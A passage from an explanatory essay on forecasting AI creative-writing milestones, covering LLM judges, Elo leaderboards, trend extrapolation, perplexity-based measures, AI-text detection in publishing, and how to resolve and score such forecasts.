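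Liu, Bahja and Lee turned the 14 tests into scores from 1 to 10 and had three models apply them to stories of 4,000 to 8,000 words. All three models had the same instructions, which included descriptions of what a 10, an 8 and a 6 should mean and a direction not to hedge towards the middle. Qwen3-80B gave a 10 in 93% of cases. Nemotron-49B gave an 8 nearly half the time, and GPT-OSS-120B spread its scores more widely, with 7 the most common.

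The researchers dropped Qwen3-80B because it barely distinguished between stories. Agreement between the other two judges was only 0.206, on a scale where 1 is perfect. No human experts scored the stories, so it isn't clear which of the two was closer to the truth. A forecast that AI stories will average 9 out of 10 on the test by some date would be almost meaningless without the name of the judge, because the stories already average more than 9 with Qwen3-80B.

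Checklists are more useful for finding a system's weaknesses than for measuring the overall quality of its stories. If experts pass the stories on pacing but fail them on originality, a developer learns what to work on. But a story can score a high total for being well paced, detailed and original in places, and still leave a reader unmoved.

### Leaderboards

Public voting sites collect preferences on a much larger scale. On LMArena, the best-known, visitors see two anonymous answers to a request and vote for one. Surge AI, a company that provides human evaluation of AI, complains that users often spend only a few seconds on this, which rewards confident prose and striking phrases. Its example is a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this criticism because it runs a rival leaderboard,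 Hemingway-bench, with expert writers as judges. But the criticism fits Chakrabarty and Dhillon's finding that general readers, who took longer, still mostly commented on flow and clarity.

EQ-Bench's Creative Writing test uses a model as the judge instead. According to LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3*, each tested model writes three pieces for each of 32 prompts, and the judge scores them against criteria and compares them in pairs. The total of 96 pieces per model is an improvement on an early version, which had 19. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* warned that the early version had wide margins of error. EQ-Bench also has a test of longer writing.

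The pairwise results are converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led the Creative Writing test with 2,216 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 2,024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1,991, according to EVY, the maker of a writing app. On that scale, Opus 4.7's 192-point lead would mean winning about 75% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5's 33-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 would mean winning only about 55%. These standings predate GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8.

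There are two reasons to treat the order with caution. EQ-Bench has used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge for its related test of emotional intelligence, and a Claude model's lead is less convincing when another Claude model is the judge. Copies of the leaderboard also go out of date. The one at LLM Stats covers 13 models and ranks Grok-4.1 Thinking first with about 1,722 points, which is low compared with the April figures.

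For forecasting, the larger difficulty is that Elo ratings only compare models with each other. A rise of 200 points shows that the judge prefers a new model's writing to that of older ones, but not how far any of them is from a good human writer. The organisers could measure that gap by entering published short stories as a competitor with its own rating. People would have to judge those contests, because a model judge with the preferences that Tutone and colleagues measured would rate the human stories too low, and models would appear to reach the milestone before they had.

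## Extending measured trends to a date

If AI systems take the same test year after year, a forecaster can extend the trend in their scores to the date when it crosses the level a milestone requires. That date depends on whether the forecaster extends the score on one benchmark, an index that combines many benchmarks, or a measure of how well models predict text.

### Fitting a curve to a benchmark

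Benchmark scores have a maximum, so they can't keep rising in a straight line. They usually rise slowly while most questions are too hard, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. The logistic is the standard curve with this S shape. If scores follow it, ln(*s* ÷ (*C* − *s*)) rises by the same amount each year, where *s* is the score and *C* is the maximum. A forecaster can therefore convert the scores with this formula, fit a straight line to them and read off the date when the line reaches the milestone's converted score.

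Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best system wrote an acceptable summary for 20% of unseen novels at the end of 2024 and 50% at the end of 2026, and that the milestone is 90%. With a ceiling of 100%, the converted score rises from −1.39 to 0 in two years, or 0.69 a year. A score of 90% converts to 2.20, which the line reaches 3.2 years after the end of 2026, in early 2030.

The true ceiling may be lower because graders make mistakes. If they wrongly fail 8% of perfect summaries, no system can score above 92%. The table shows how the date changes with the ceiling.

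| Assumed ceiling | Curve's score for the end of 2025 | Date of reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3% | Early 2030 |
| 95% | 33.5% | Late 2030 |
| 92% | 33.6% | End of 2031 |
| 91% | 33.6% | Late 2032 |
| 89% | 33.7% | Never |

All five curves fit the past scores almost equally well, so those scores can't show which ceiling is right. The organisers would have to measure the ceiling, for example by having the graders mark summaries that experts had already found to be correct. The date of a milestone in the middle of the curve depends much less on the ceiling. If the milestone were 70% instead of 90%, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 92% would delay the date by only about seven weeks.

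Small samples are as much of a problem. If the 50% came from only 20 novels, its standard error is 11 percentage points. Even with a ceiling of exactly 100%, a true score of 61% would move the crossing up to late 2028, and a true score of 39% would delay it to mid-2032.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A logistic curve through those two points, with a floor of 25%, the score expected from guessing, and a ceiling of 100%, predicts about 97% for 2025. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% that year. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. With the ceiling lowered to 93%, a logistic curve through the same two points predicts 92%, which is much closer to GPT-4.1's score.

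Long-form writing lacks even this much data. Kim and colleagues' results from early 2024 and Liu and colleagues' from spring 2026 used different texts and different grading, so they can't be combined to measure a trend. Testing several generations of models on the same texts with the same graders would give a better series. A good score to track would be how often graders prefer a model's writing to a human's, because equality is at 50%, in the middle of the curve, where the 100% ceiling matters least. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best model won about 34% of its comparisons with human summaries.

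### Worn-out benchmarks and sudden jumps

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their maximum within two years of release, and that test questions from many widely used benchmarks have leaked into training data. A forecast for 2035 could then have to extend a series of scores that stopped in 2028. A harder benchmark usually replaces the old one, but its scores start near zero, so they can't simply continue the earlier trend.

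A system can also improve steadily while its score stays near zero. The novel-summary milestone drafted earlier allows at most two errors in a summary, which would contain about 68 claims, and requires passing summaries for at least 18 of 20 novels. The table shows how a system would do in the first round of the test if its error rate per claim halved every year, its errors were independent and it covered all the key points.

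| Year | Errors per claim | Summaries that pass | Chance of passing on 18 of 20 novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 4% | 49% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 2% | 84% | 38% |
| 5 | 1% | 97% | 98% |

The last column shows no progress for three years and then complete success within two, even though the error rate shows the same improvement every year.

Since the early 2020s, researchers have argued about whether all-or-nothing scoring explains why some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. Those who think it does point out that many of the tests gave credit only for a perfect answer, and that the same models improved smoothly when the scoring allowed partial credit. But a publisher who needs a summary without serious errors cannot use one that is only partly right, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew gradually.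 Forecasting such a jump depends on whether somebody measured the gradual improvement beforehand. For summaries, the measure could be errors per claim, provided the forecaster also knows roughly what error rate the milestone requires.

The arithmetic doesn't rule out genuine jumps. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers preferred human extracts to AI ones until GPT-4o was trained on an author's books, after which they preferred the AI extracts. Extending a line through the scores of ordinary prompted models would not have predicted that change.

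### What a capability index measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each candidate's ability and each test's difficulty from the candidates' results. This puts new and old models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests. The index can keep rising after any one benchmark becomes too easy to measure further progress.

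In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. Two months earlier, it estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI calls extending such a trend a "naive forecast", and the slope is uncertain. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154 in Epoch AI's data, which is 20 points below Claude Fable 5.2's score a year later, though Epoch AI may have recalculated the scale in between.

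The trend has also changed slope before. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time developers began to rely on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then held the lead. The rate of improvement in Anthropic's models roughly doubled too, but only in late 2025. If that is right, the slope of the best score depends partly on which company is ahead and when it adopted a new training method, which a straight-line forecast does not take into account.

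For writing, the larger problem is that the index gives each model a single number, built mostly from tests whose answers a program can check, which are cheap to run on every new model. A program cannot check whether a novel's ending satisfies its readers, so fiction is bound to have little influence on that number. When Epoch AI examined whether progress had accelerated, its measures included the index as well as METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes half the time) and a composite of mathematics tests.

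Writing ability and general ability can also change separately. Expert readers came to favour GPT-4o's writing after it was trained on an author's books, but this training is unlikely to have made the model much better at mathematics.

The index could still help if somebody first measured how it relates to writing performance. A researcher would give a writing test to many models with known index scores and find the score at which they tend to pass. Suppose, again as an illustration, that models at 154 passed on 20% of novels and models at 174 passed on 50%. A logistic curve through those points would put a 90% pass rate at a score of about 206. The best model would reach that score in early 2029 at 14 points a year, or in late 2028 at 16.6 points a year. The date would depend on both the logistic curve and the index trend, so an error in either would affect it.

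### Predicting the next word

Developers also measure progress by how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token in the text, measured in nats. In the earlier example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and then "the" a probability of 0.77. If the text contains those words, their losses are 0.82 and 0.26, and the average is 0.54. The perplexity is *e*^0.54, or 1.7, equivalent to a choice between 1.7 equally likely words.

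Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because people's next words are partly unpredictable. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) describes how the loss above this minimum falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as developers add computing, data and model size. Forecasters can therefore predict loss far better than they can predict a score on a writing test, but they still have to work out what a given loss means.

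### The Direct Approach

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed what became known as the Direct Approach. They asked how much text an ideal reader would need to tell a model's output from a person's. This reader knows exactly how likely a person and the model each are to write any given token. If a person has a 2% chance of writing the next token and the model has a 3% chance, seeing that token multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by 1.5. Other tokens lower those odds, but over a long text the odds tend to move towards the correct answer.

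The average drift per token is *e*, the gap in nats between the model's loss and the floor. A reader who starts from even odds and wants to be 95% sure needs odds of 19 to 1. Since ln 19 is 2.94, the text must be about 2.94 ÷ *e* tokens long. A novel of 100,000 words has about 133,000 tokens, so a model would need a gap of about 0.00002 nats for its novels to usually get past the ideal reader.

Real readers are slower, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide each step by a "slowdown" factor. The table shows the largest gap a model could have and still go undetected to the end of a text, for three text lengths.

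| Text | Tokens | Ideal reader | Reader 10 times slower | Reader 53 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450-word extract | 600 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Typical scientific paper | 5,600 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| 100,000-word novel | 133,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) estimates GPT-4's gap at 0.14, based on a guess at its training compute and a published scaling law. An ideal reader would recognise its text as machine-written after about 21 tokens, or 16 words.

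The size of the slowdown is mostly guesswork. The figure of 53 is the median of an internal poll at Epoch AI, and the poll's 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. Liu derived a range of 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60% to 70% of the time after reading about 30 to 50 tokens. But the game used several bots, and Liu had a cost estimate only for GPT-4.

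The forecast depends heavily on this guess because the loss falls so slowly as computing increases. Under the scaling law that Liu uses, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much computing. Moving the slowdown from 10 to 290 changes the computing needed for any given length by a factor of more than three billion, while going from a scientific paper to a novel raises it by a factor of about a billion.

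People have reached opposite conclusions with the same method. Liu calculated that training a larger GPT to write convincing scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output, and concluded that the first human-level AI would almost certainly be something else. Epoch AI's model included growth in spending and improvements in hardware and algorithms. It also lowered the computing requirement, because the method gives an upper limit. The model gave a 57% chance of "transformative" AI by 2030, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The median date was 2029, and the 10% and 90% dates were 2025 and 2084.

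For a novel, anyone checking whether a model's gap is 0.00002 must also know the floor more precisely than that. Liu quotes an estimate of 1.69 nats per token for general text, which its creators published without a margin of error. An error of 0.01 in the floor would be 500 times the gap.

### Why passing as human is not writing well

The Direct Approach assumes that a model nobody can distinguish from people must be at least as competent as they are. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that a model can also be competent while being easy to distinguish from people, since a program can play Go superbly in a style no person would use. So the method can set an upper limit on how hard it is to write well, but a model may write well long before reaching it.

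General readers leaned towards the AI extracts that Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained by ordinary prompting, although a detector recognised nearly all of them as AI-written. An ideal reader would notice even differences that nobody cares about, such as a slightly unusual rate of semicolons, and across 133,000 tokens a tiny difference would be enough to identify the text as machine-written.

Text that passes as human-written isn't necessarily good either. A model that perfectly imitated the manuscripts publishers receive would mostly write novels that publishers would reject. Imitation would produce good novels only if the training text consisted of good novels, and there are far fewer of those.

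A model can have a low average loss and still make the errors that matter most. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models. For example, a model that gives the correct next word a 51% chance every time always ranks that word highest, but has a loss of 0.67. A model that gives the correct word a 99% chance nine times out of ten and a 10% chance the other time has a loss of only 0.24, although it probably gets the tenth word wrong, and that word might be an important one, such as the murderer's name in a summary of a detective novel.

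### The proposal to use perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Under these standards, each company would agree not to pass a certain level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He also published OpenAI's own figures, which companies normally keep secret. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called on AI companies to adopt such limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

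Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after its first round of training. But he objected to basing a limit on it, because loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Kaplan also warned that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could spend the intervening time finding better ways to train models.

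Anthropic's figures support his point about what loss leaves out. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. (This index is a modified version of Epoch AI's, and its scores are not directly comparable with the 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.) According to *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's article, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3, 0.876 against about 0.90, but scored only 137. Ranking the three models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first.

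The same gap appears in writing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's chart, although almost three years separate them. In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's models went from stopping early to finishing long stories with very few detected contradictions during those years. Most of that improvement must have come from later training, and a forecaster who followed the loss would have missed it.

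Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in loss. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight (downloadable) reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half as fast as the best open-weight models improved overall. Loss is therefore useful, since it tracks the other half, but a date based on loss alone would probably be too late. Nobody has made the same calculation with a writing test in place of the index.

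The trend is also hard to apply to writing because OpenAI measured its loss on code from its own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the data as 13 models tested on one fixed set. Ivanov found that open-weight models' perplexities on code and on web text rise and fall together, so OpenAI's models have probably improved on prose too, but he did not look at fiction separately. Using OpenAI's loss of 0.90 in the Direct Approach would also be a mistake, because it is well below the estimated floor of 1.69 for general text. Code is more predictable than prose, and the two figures may count tokens differently.

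Comparisons between companies are even harder, because a model trained on more novels will predict novels better without necessarily inventing better ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) refused to compare models by loss because they had trained the models on different collections of text. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable.

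The trend in OpenAI's figures is also awkward to extend. Cotra and colleagues found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If a writing milestone needed a further drop of 0.1, reaching it would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

Which rate will last depends on why the loss fell. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its first stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, much of the drop is catching up, and the fast rate should fade. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a flaw in the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, because OpenAI's test set is small. The acceleration could also last, especially if AI is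 speeding up AI research. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. With less than a year of data at the new rate, a forecaster has little basis for choosing one rate over the other, and should give the date each implies, with a probability for each.

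## Deciding whether a milestone has been reached

When a forecast's deadline arrives, someone has to decide whether the event happened. If the milestone is a test, the organisers know how the system produced each text because they watched it write. Deciding whether AI has written a bestseller or won a prize depends on knowing how an author worked in private, and an author who used a language model may hide or deny it. As of early December 2026, no openly AI-written book is known to have made the *New York Times* bestseller list. It is much harder to establish whether a book with undisclosed AI text has done so.

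### Why authors keep quiet

In an essay in Fortune (2026), a memoirist describes telling reviewers about using AI. The reviewers praised the book, and one contest scored it 9.5 out of 10, but agents and publishers lost interest once they learned about the AI use. The romance novelist Coral Hart, who has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose such use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), a news item from a company that sells AI writing software.

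An author can honestly deny that a book contains AI-generated text and be wrong. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the US release of the horror novel *Shy Girl*. The founder of the detector Pangram had run a test suggesting that AI generated 78% of the text, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The author denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book, Northeastern University reports. If that account is right, a signed statement from an author can't settle how a book was written, because the author may not know.

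A publisher's decision cannot establish whether a milestone has been reached. Holloway reports in *A Tale of Two Seven-Figure Deals* that publishers dropped Jerry Falade's debut novel because they felt they could no longer substantiate that it was free of AI assistance. Their decision shows how much risk they would accept and is not a finding that Falade used AI.

### AI text in self-published novels

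Since few authors say whether they used AI, researchers have turned to AI-text detectors. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, examined 14,419 genre fiction ebooks, nearly all self-published, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded titles that never ranked better than 1.5 million on Amazon, then drew books at random within genres and release periods. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily Amazon sales data up to June 2026. None of the books had a statement on whether it contained AI text.

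The researchers ran every chapter through version 3.3 of Pangram, which divides a text into short windows and labels each one. A book's score is the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written". They called a book's AI text "substantial" if its score was above 25%. The table shows each group's share of books, and its share of sales and revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days.

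| Windows flagged | Books | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| More than 50% (included in the row above) | 15.0% | 7.9% | 7.1% |

The 25% threshold is low for a milestone about books that AI has *written*. Raising it to 50% removes a quarter of the books in the substantial group and about a third of that group's sales. The estimate also depends on which books the researchers test. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in readers' reviews, cites an estimate that more than half of Amazon's 2025 releases contained AI text, compared with 37% of the books in this sample. But this sample goes back to early 2023, when there was almost no AI text, and leaves out books that hardly sold.

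Books with substantial AI text sold worse than average, but some did very well. In its first year, the most successful one sold 80,431 copies, or about 1,500 a week, and earned $643,000. By the second quarter of 2026, the share of sales from books with substantial AI text had reached about 20%.

The most quoted result is that books with substantial AI text made up 31% of new entrants to the "Top 25". Chakrabarty and colleagues built these lists themselves by ranking the sampled books within each genre by their median Amazon sales rank for the quarter, so the figure doesn't describe *New York Times* bestsellers. If the sample contained one in ten of the novels on sale, the 25th book on a list would be roughly the 250th in its genre. The lists also exclude most traditionally published novels, which are the main competition on the newspaper's list. The eight genre lists have only 200 places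 in total, so the 31% probably represents a few dozen books.

The study does matter for bestseller forecasts, because it shows how AI could help reach a sales milestone through the number of books published. According to press reports that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, Hart released more than 200 novels in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of at most 250 each. No single book needs a high chance of success. If each AI novel had a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a bestseller, 100,000 of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one, even if the models never improved.

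### A bestseller with a disputed origin

*Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, is the nearest thing to a test case. Wolfe first published it as a Kindle ebook, and in February 2026 Simon & Schuster paid a seven-figure sum for it and a sequel. Chakrabarty and colleagues name no authors or titles in their study, but an article in *The Atlantic* (published in Arabic by Annabaa as *أول رواية مكتوبة بالذكاء الاصطناعي تدخل قوائم الأكثر مبيعًا؟*) identified *Daggermouth* as the most popular book in the study's group with substantial AI text. Holloway puts the alleged share of AI text at 60% and says Simon & Schuster had so far stood by Wolfe.

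The book has sold well. It spent months on *USA Today*'s list, Pan Macmillan describes it as an instant *Sunday Times* bestseller on its *Daggermouth* page, and it was first in hardcover fiction on the *Publishers Weekly* list in Associated Press' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026). Each list has its own method, so none of them can resolve a question about the *New York Times* list.

Suppose the book also made the newspaper's list. A question that requires an AI's name on the cover would still resolve to "no". For a question about a book "written by a language model", the resolver would have a detector score but no admission that a model wrote it. The score does not distinguish between a passage that a model wrote from scratch and one that it edited, if Pangram gives both a label other than "Human Written". The score is also based on the ebook, which the publisher may have revised for the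 hardcover. Even if a model did produce 60% of the sentences, the resolver would have to decide whether the book counts as "written by" the model.

Many of the book's readers reject the evidence altogether. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes one who complains of speculation based on "faulty software", with no proof and no admission from the author. Arithmetic can help determine whether the software is faulty.

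### How many false alarms to expect

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts in a test on 566,745 texts from 15 domains. The chance that a flagged text is human depends on both these rates and how common AI texts are. If *a* is the share of AI texts, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the miss rate, the share of flagged texts that people wrote is *f*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *m*)*a*].

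For example, a competition with 10,000 entries might include 100 written by AI. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human entries would flag 99 people and nearly all of the AI entries, so about half of the accusations would be false. The table shows the share of false accusations for other rates, with the miss rate fixed at 0.14%.

| False-alarm rate | 1% of entries by AI | 5% of entries by AI | 23% of entries by AI |
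|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 16% | 3% |
| 5% | 83% | 49% | 14% |

Almost all accusations would be correct at the stated rate, but that rate is an average, and a detector may do worse on a particular kind of writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. According to Chakrabarty and colleagues, earlier versions of Pangram made more false accusations against non-native writers of English than Pangram 3.3 does. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of one group and 0.2% of another, testing 1,000 honest entrants from each would produce 20 false accusations in the first group and 2 in the second, a difference that the overall rate of 1.1% would hide.

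Longer texts are also more likely to contain a window flagged by mistake. If Pangram divided a novel into 250 windows and wrongly flagged each one independently at the 0.04% rate, about 10% of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged window and drop out of the "no AI text" group. That could account for around 7 of the 17 percentage points in the study's middle group. Chance errors would almost never flag more than 25% of a novel's windows, so a false score that high would need a systematic cause, such as an author whose style the detector consistently mistakes for a model's.

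Misses are the larger danger for anyone ruling that a book is *not* by AI. An older version of Pangram missed 97% of the extracts by the fine-tuned GPT-4o models. If 20% of books came from such models and the detector missed the same proportion of them, a book that passed would still have a 19.5% chance of being by AI, almost the same as before the test.

### Prizes

In 2026, AI detectors flagged stories connected with the Commonwealth Short Story Prize and the Caine Prize for African writing. Subsequent reviews cleared the writers of the allegations, and critics raised concerns about bias. A resolver should therefore treat those stories as human work and be wary of relying on detectors.

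Prizewinners are also more exposed to false alarms than other writers, because many people test their work. If people run 20 human-written shortlisted stories through five detectors, each with an independent 1% false-alarm rate, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would lower this figure. News of a single flag may then spread without mention of the other 99 results.

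The 2026 Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, shows that suspicion of AI use and an admission of plagiarism may not settle whether a writer used AI. The jury removed Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* from its longlist, with AI use and plagiarism both at issue. Orélien denied using AI but admitted "mistakes" over plagiarism, according to Rivet's *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'* (2026). Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that he then tried to gather evidence that he had written the book himself, but gave up. His German publisher cancelled its edition, citing undisclosed AI use. None of this proves that he used AI, since a writer who didn't use it may have no way to show that.

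Philippe Jaenada, who won the Prix Goncourt, told French radio the day after the award that he had used ChatGPT three times while writing his novel (Entangled Text's *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used* (2026)). His win would meet a carelessly worded milestone, such as "a novel written with the help of AI wins a major prize", though nobody would conclude that an AI had won the prize.

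Japan's Hoshi award avoids much of this by permitting AI. In 2026, entrants disclosed AI use in 491 of 2,107 entries, or 23%. The resolver doesn't need a detector to find those entries, and entrants have less reason to lie. However, the total doesn't show how much of each story came from a model.

Disclosure also makes it possible to compare the success rates of AI entries and others. If AI entries were exactly as good as the rest, each place on a shortlist would have a 23% chance of going to one. A shortlist of ten would still contain none about 7% of the time, so a single year without an AI finalist would be only modest evidence that AI entries were worse. An AI win would also be weaker evidence of quality than it seemed, because AI entries would win about 23% of prizes through their numbers alone. Several years of results, with entrants stating what the model did, would be more informative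 than any one winner.

### Proving that an AI wrote it

It is usually much easier to prove that an AI can write a certain kind of book than that a person wrote one alone. A language model can write another novel in front of witnesses within days and at little cost, but a novelist can't repeat a year's work that way. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who denies using AI to write *Wild Horse Country*, has offered drafts, handwritten notes and research, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. These are the right things to ask for, but many honest writers throw their drafts away, and a dishonest one could use a model to produce some.

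The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever claims that an AI has reached the milestone. A resolver could proceed as follows.

1. Before forecasting opens, the resolver publishes the criteria, the date that will count as the date of arrival, and the result if the evidence is incomplete. Nobody with a stake in the forecast, the book or the system may act as resolver.
2. Within six months of the book's success, the claimant hands over a full log containing the model's version and settings, every prompt, every output (including rejected ones) and every later edit. The model's provider checks the log against its own records.
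3. A program matches the published text with the outputs. At least 98% of the words must come from them, in the same order, and the resolver reads all the changes.
4. The same system writes a second novel under supervision. Observers open a sealed plan on the day, run the system on an account that they control and allow no human help.
5. Nine readers judge the supervised novel, mixed in with published ones and without knowing its origin, against a standard fixed in advance.
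6. The resolver publishes a ruling of "reached", "not reached" or "not shown", with the evidence, the reasons and any dissent. Anyone may appeal within 60 days, but only with new evidence.

The log shows human help that can't be seen in the finished book. If a person had the model write ten versions of every chapter and chose the best, a 100,000-word novel would have a log of a million words. The 98% rule limits rewriting but still lets a person change 2,000 words, which is enough for a new ending, so somebody has to read the changes as well as count them.

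The supervised novel guards against the opposite fraud, in which a person writes a book and credits it to a model for the publicity. A log can be forged, particularly if the model ran on the claimant's own computer and no provider has a record. The six-month limit applies because companies withdraw old models, and observers can't supervise them after that.

A single repeat, whether it succeeds or fails, is weaker evidence than it seems. A system that writes a publishable novel one time in ten has probably had nine failures that nobody saw. If the milestone concerns reliable ability, the resolver should require a fixed number of successes in a series, as the novel milestone drafted earlier does. If the milestone concerns only the bestseller list, the supervised novel has to be good enough to make the claim about the first book believable, but it doesn't have to sell.

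The resolver should not also ask the readers to guess which novel is by AI, since that would draw their attention away from quality, or to rule on copying, which software can help to detect. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured how much of a book is made up of phrases of at least five words that also appear in one to five other books but nowhere in a huge collection of web text. The average was 41.6% for top-selling books with substantial AI text, 37.2% for self-published bestsellers with none, and 19.1% for prizewinning and prize-nominated fiction. These overlaps don't prove copying from any particular book. A fixed limit of, say, 30% would fail many human bestsellers, so the resolver should compare the novel with others of its genre.

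A detector can play a small part in this procedure by helping a resolver choose which books to investigate, as long as the resolver never treats a flag as proof or ends an investigation because of a clean result.

The procedure can't expose an author who stays silent about using AI, so the ruling in that case should be "not shown". Forecasters need to know in advance whether "not shown" counts as "no". Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI-written novel will make the list by 2030, and a 30% chance that its origin will be proved in time if it does. The forecast should be 60% if the question is whether such a novel makes the list, and 18% (60% × 30%) if the question is whether a resolver can establish that it did.

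The rules should also cover late confessions. An author might admit in 2031 that a model wrote a bestseller from 2027. If the question asked when the milestone would be reached, the answer is 2027, and the resolver should correct the record however long ago the question closed. Reversing payments may be impractical once a prediction market has paid out, so its rules should set a final date for new evidence and state that a "no" means only that nobody had proved otherwise by then.

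## Scoring past forecasts and revising the next

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 20% chance still happens one time in five. Judging forecasts therefore requires scoring them across many milestones.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

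The score reflects two abilities, which *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists as calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they consider 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Resolution, which is unrelated to resolution criteria, means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose three people forecast ten writing milestones, and AI reaches three of them by the deadline.

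| Forecaster | The three milestones AI reaches | Two that it misses | The other five that it misses | Brier score |
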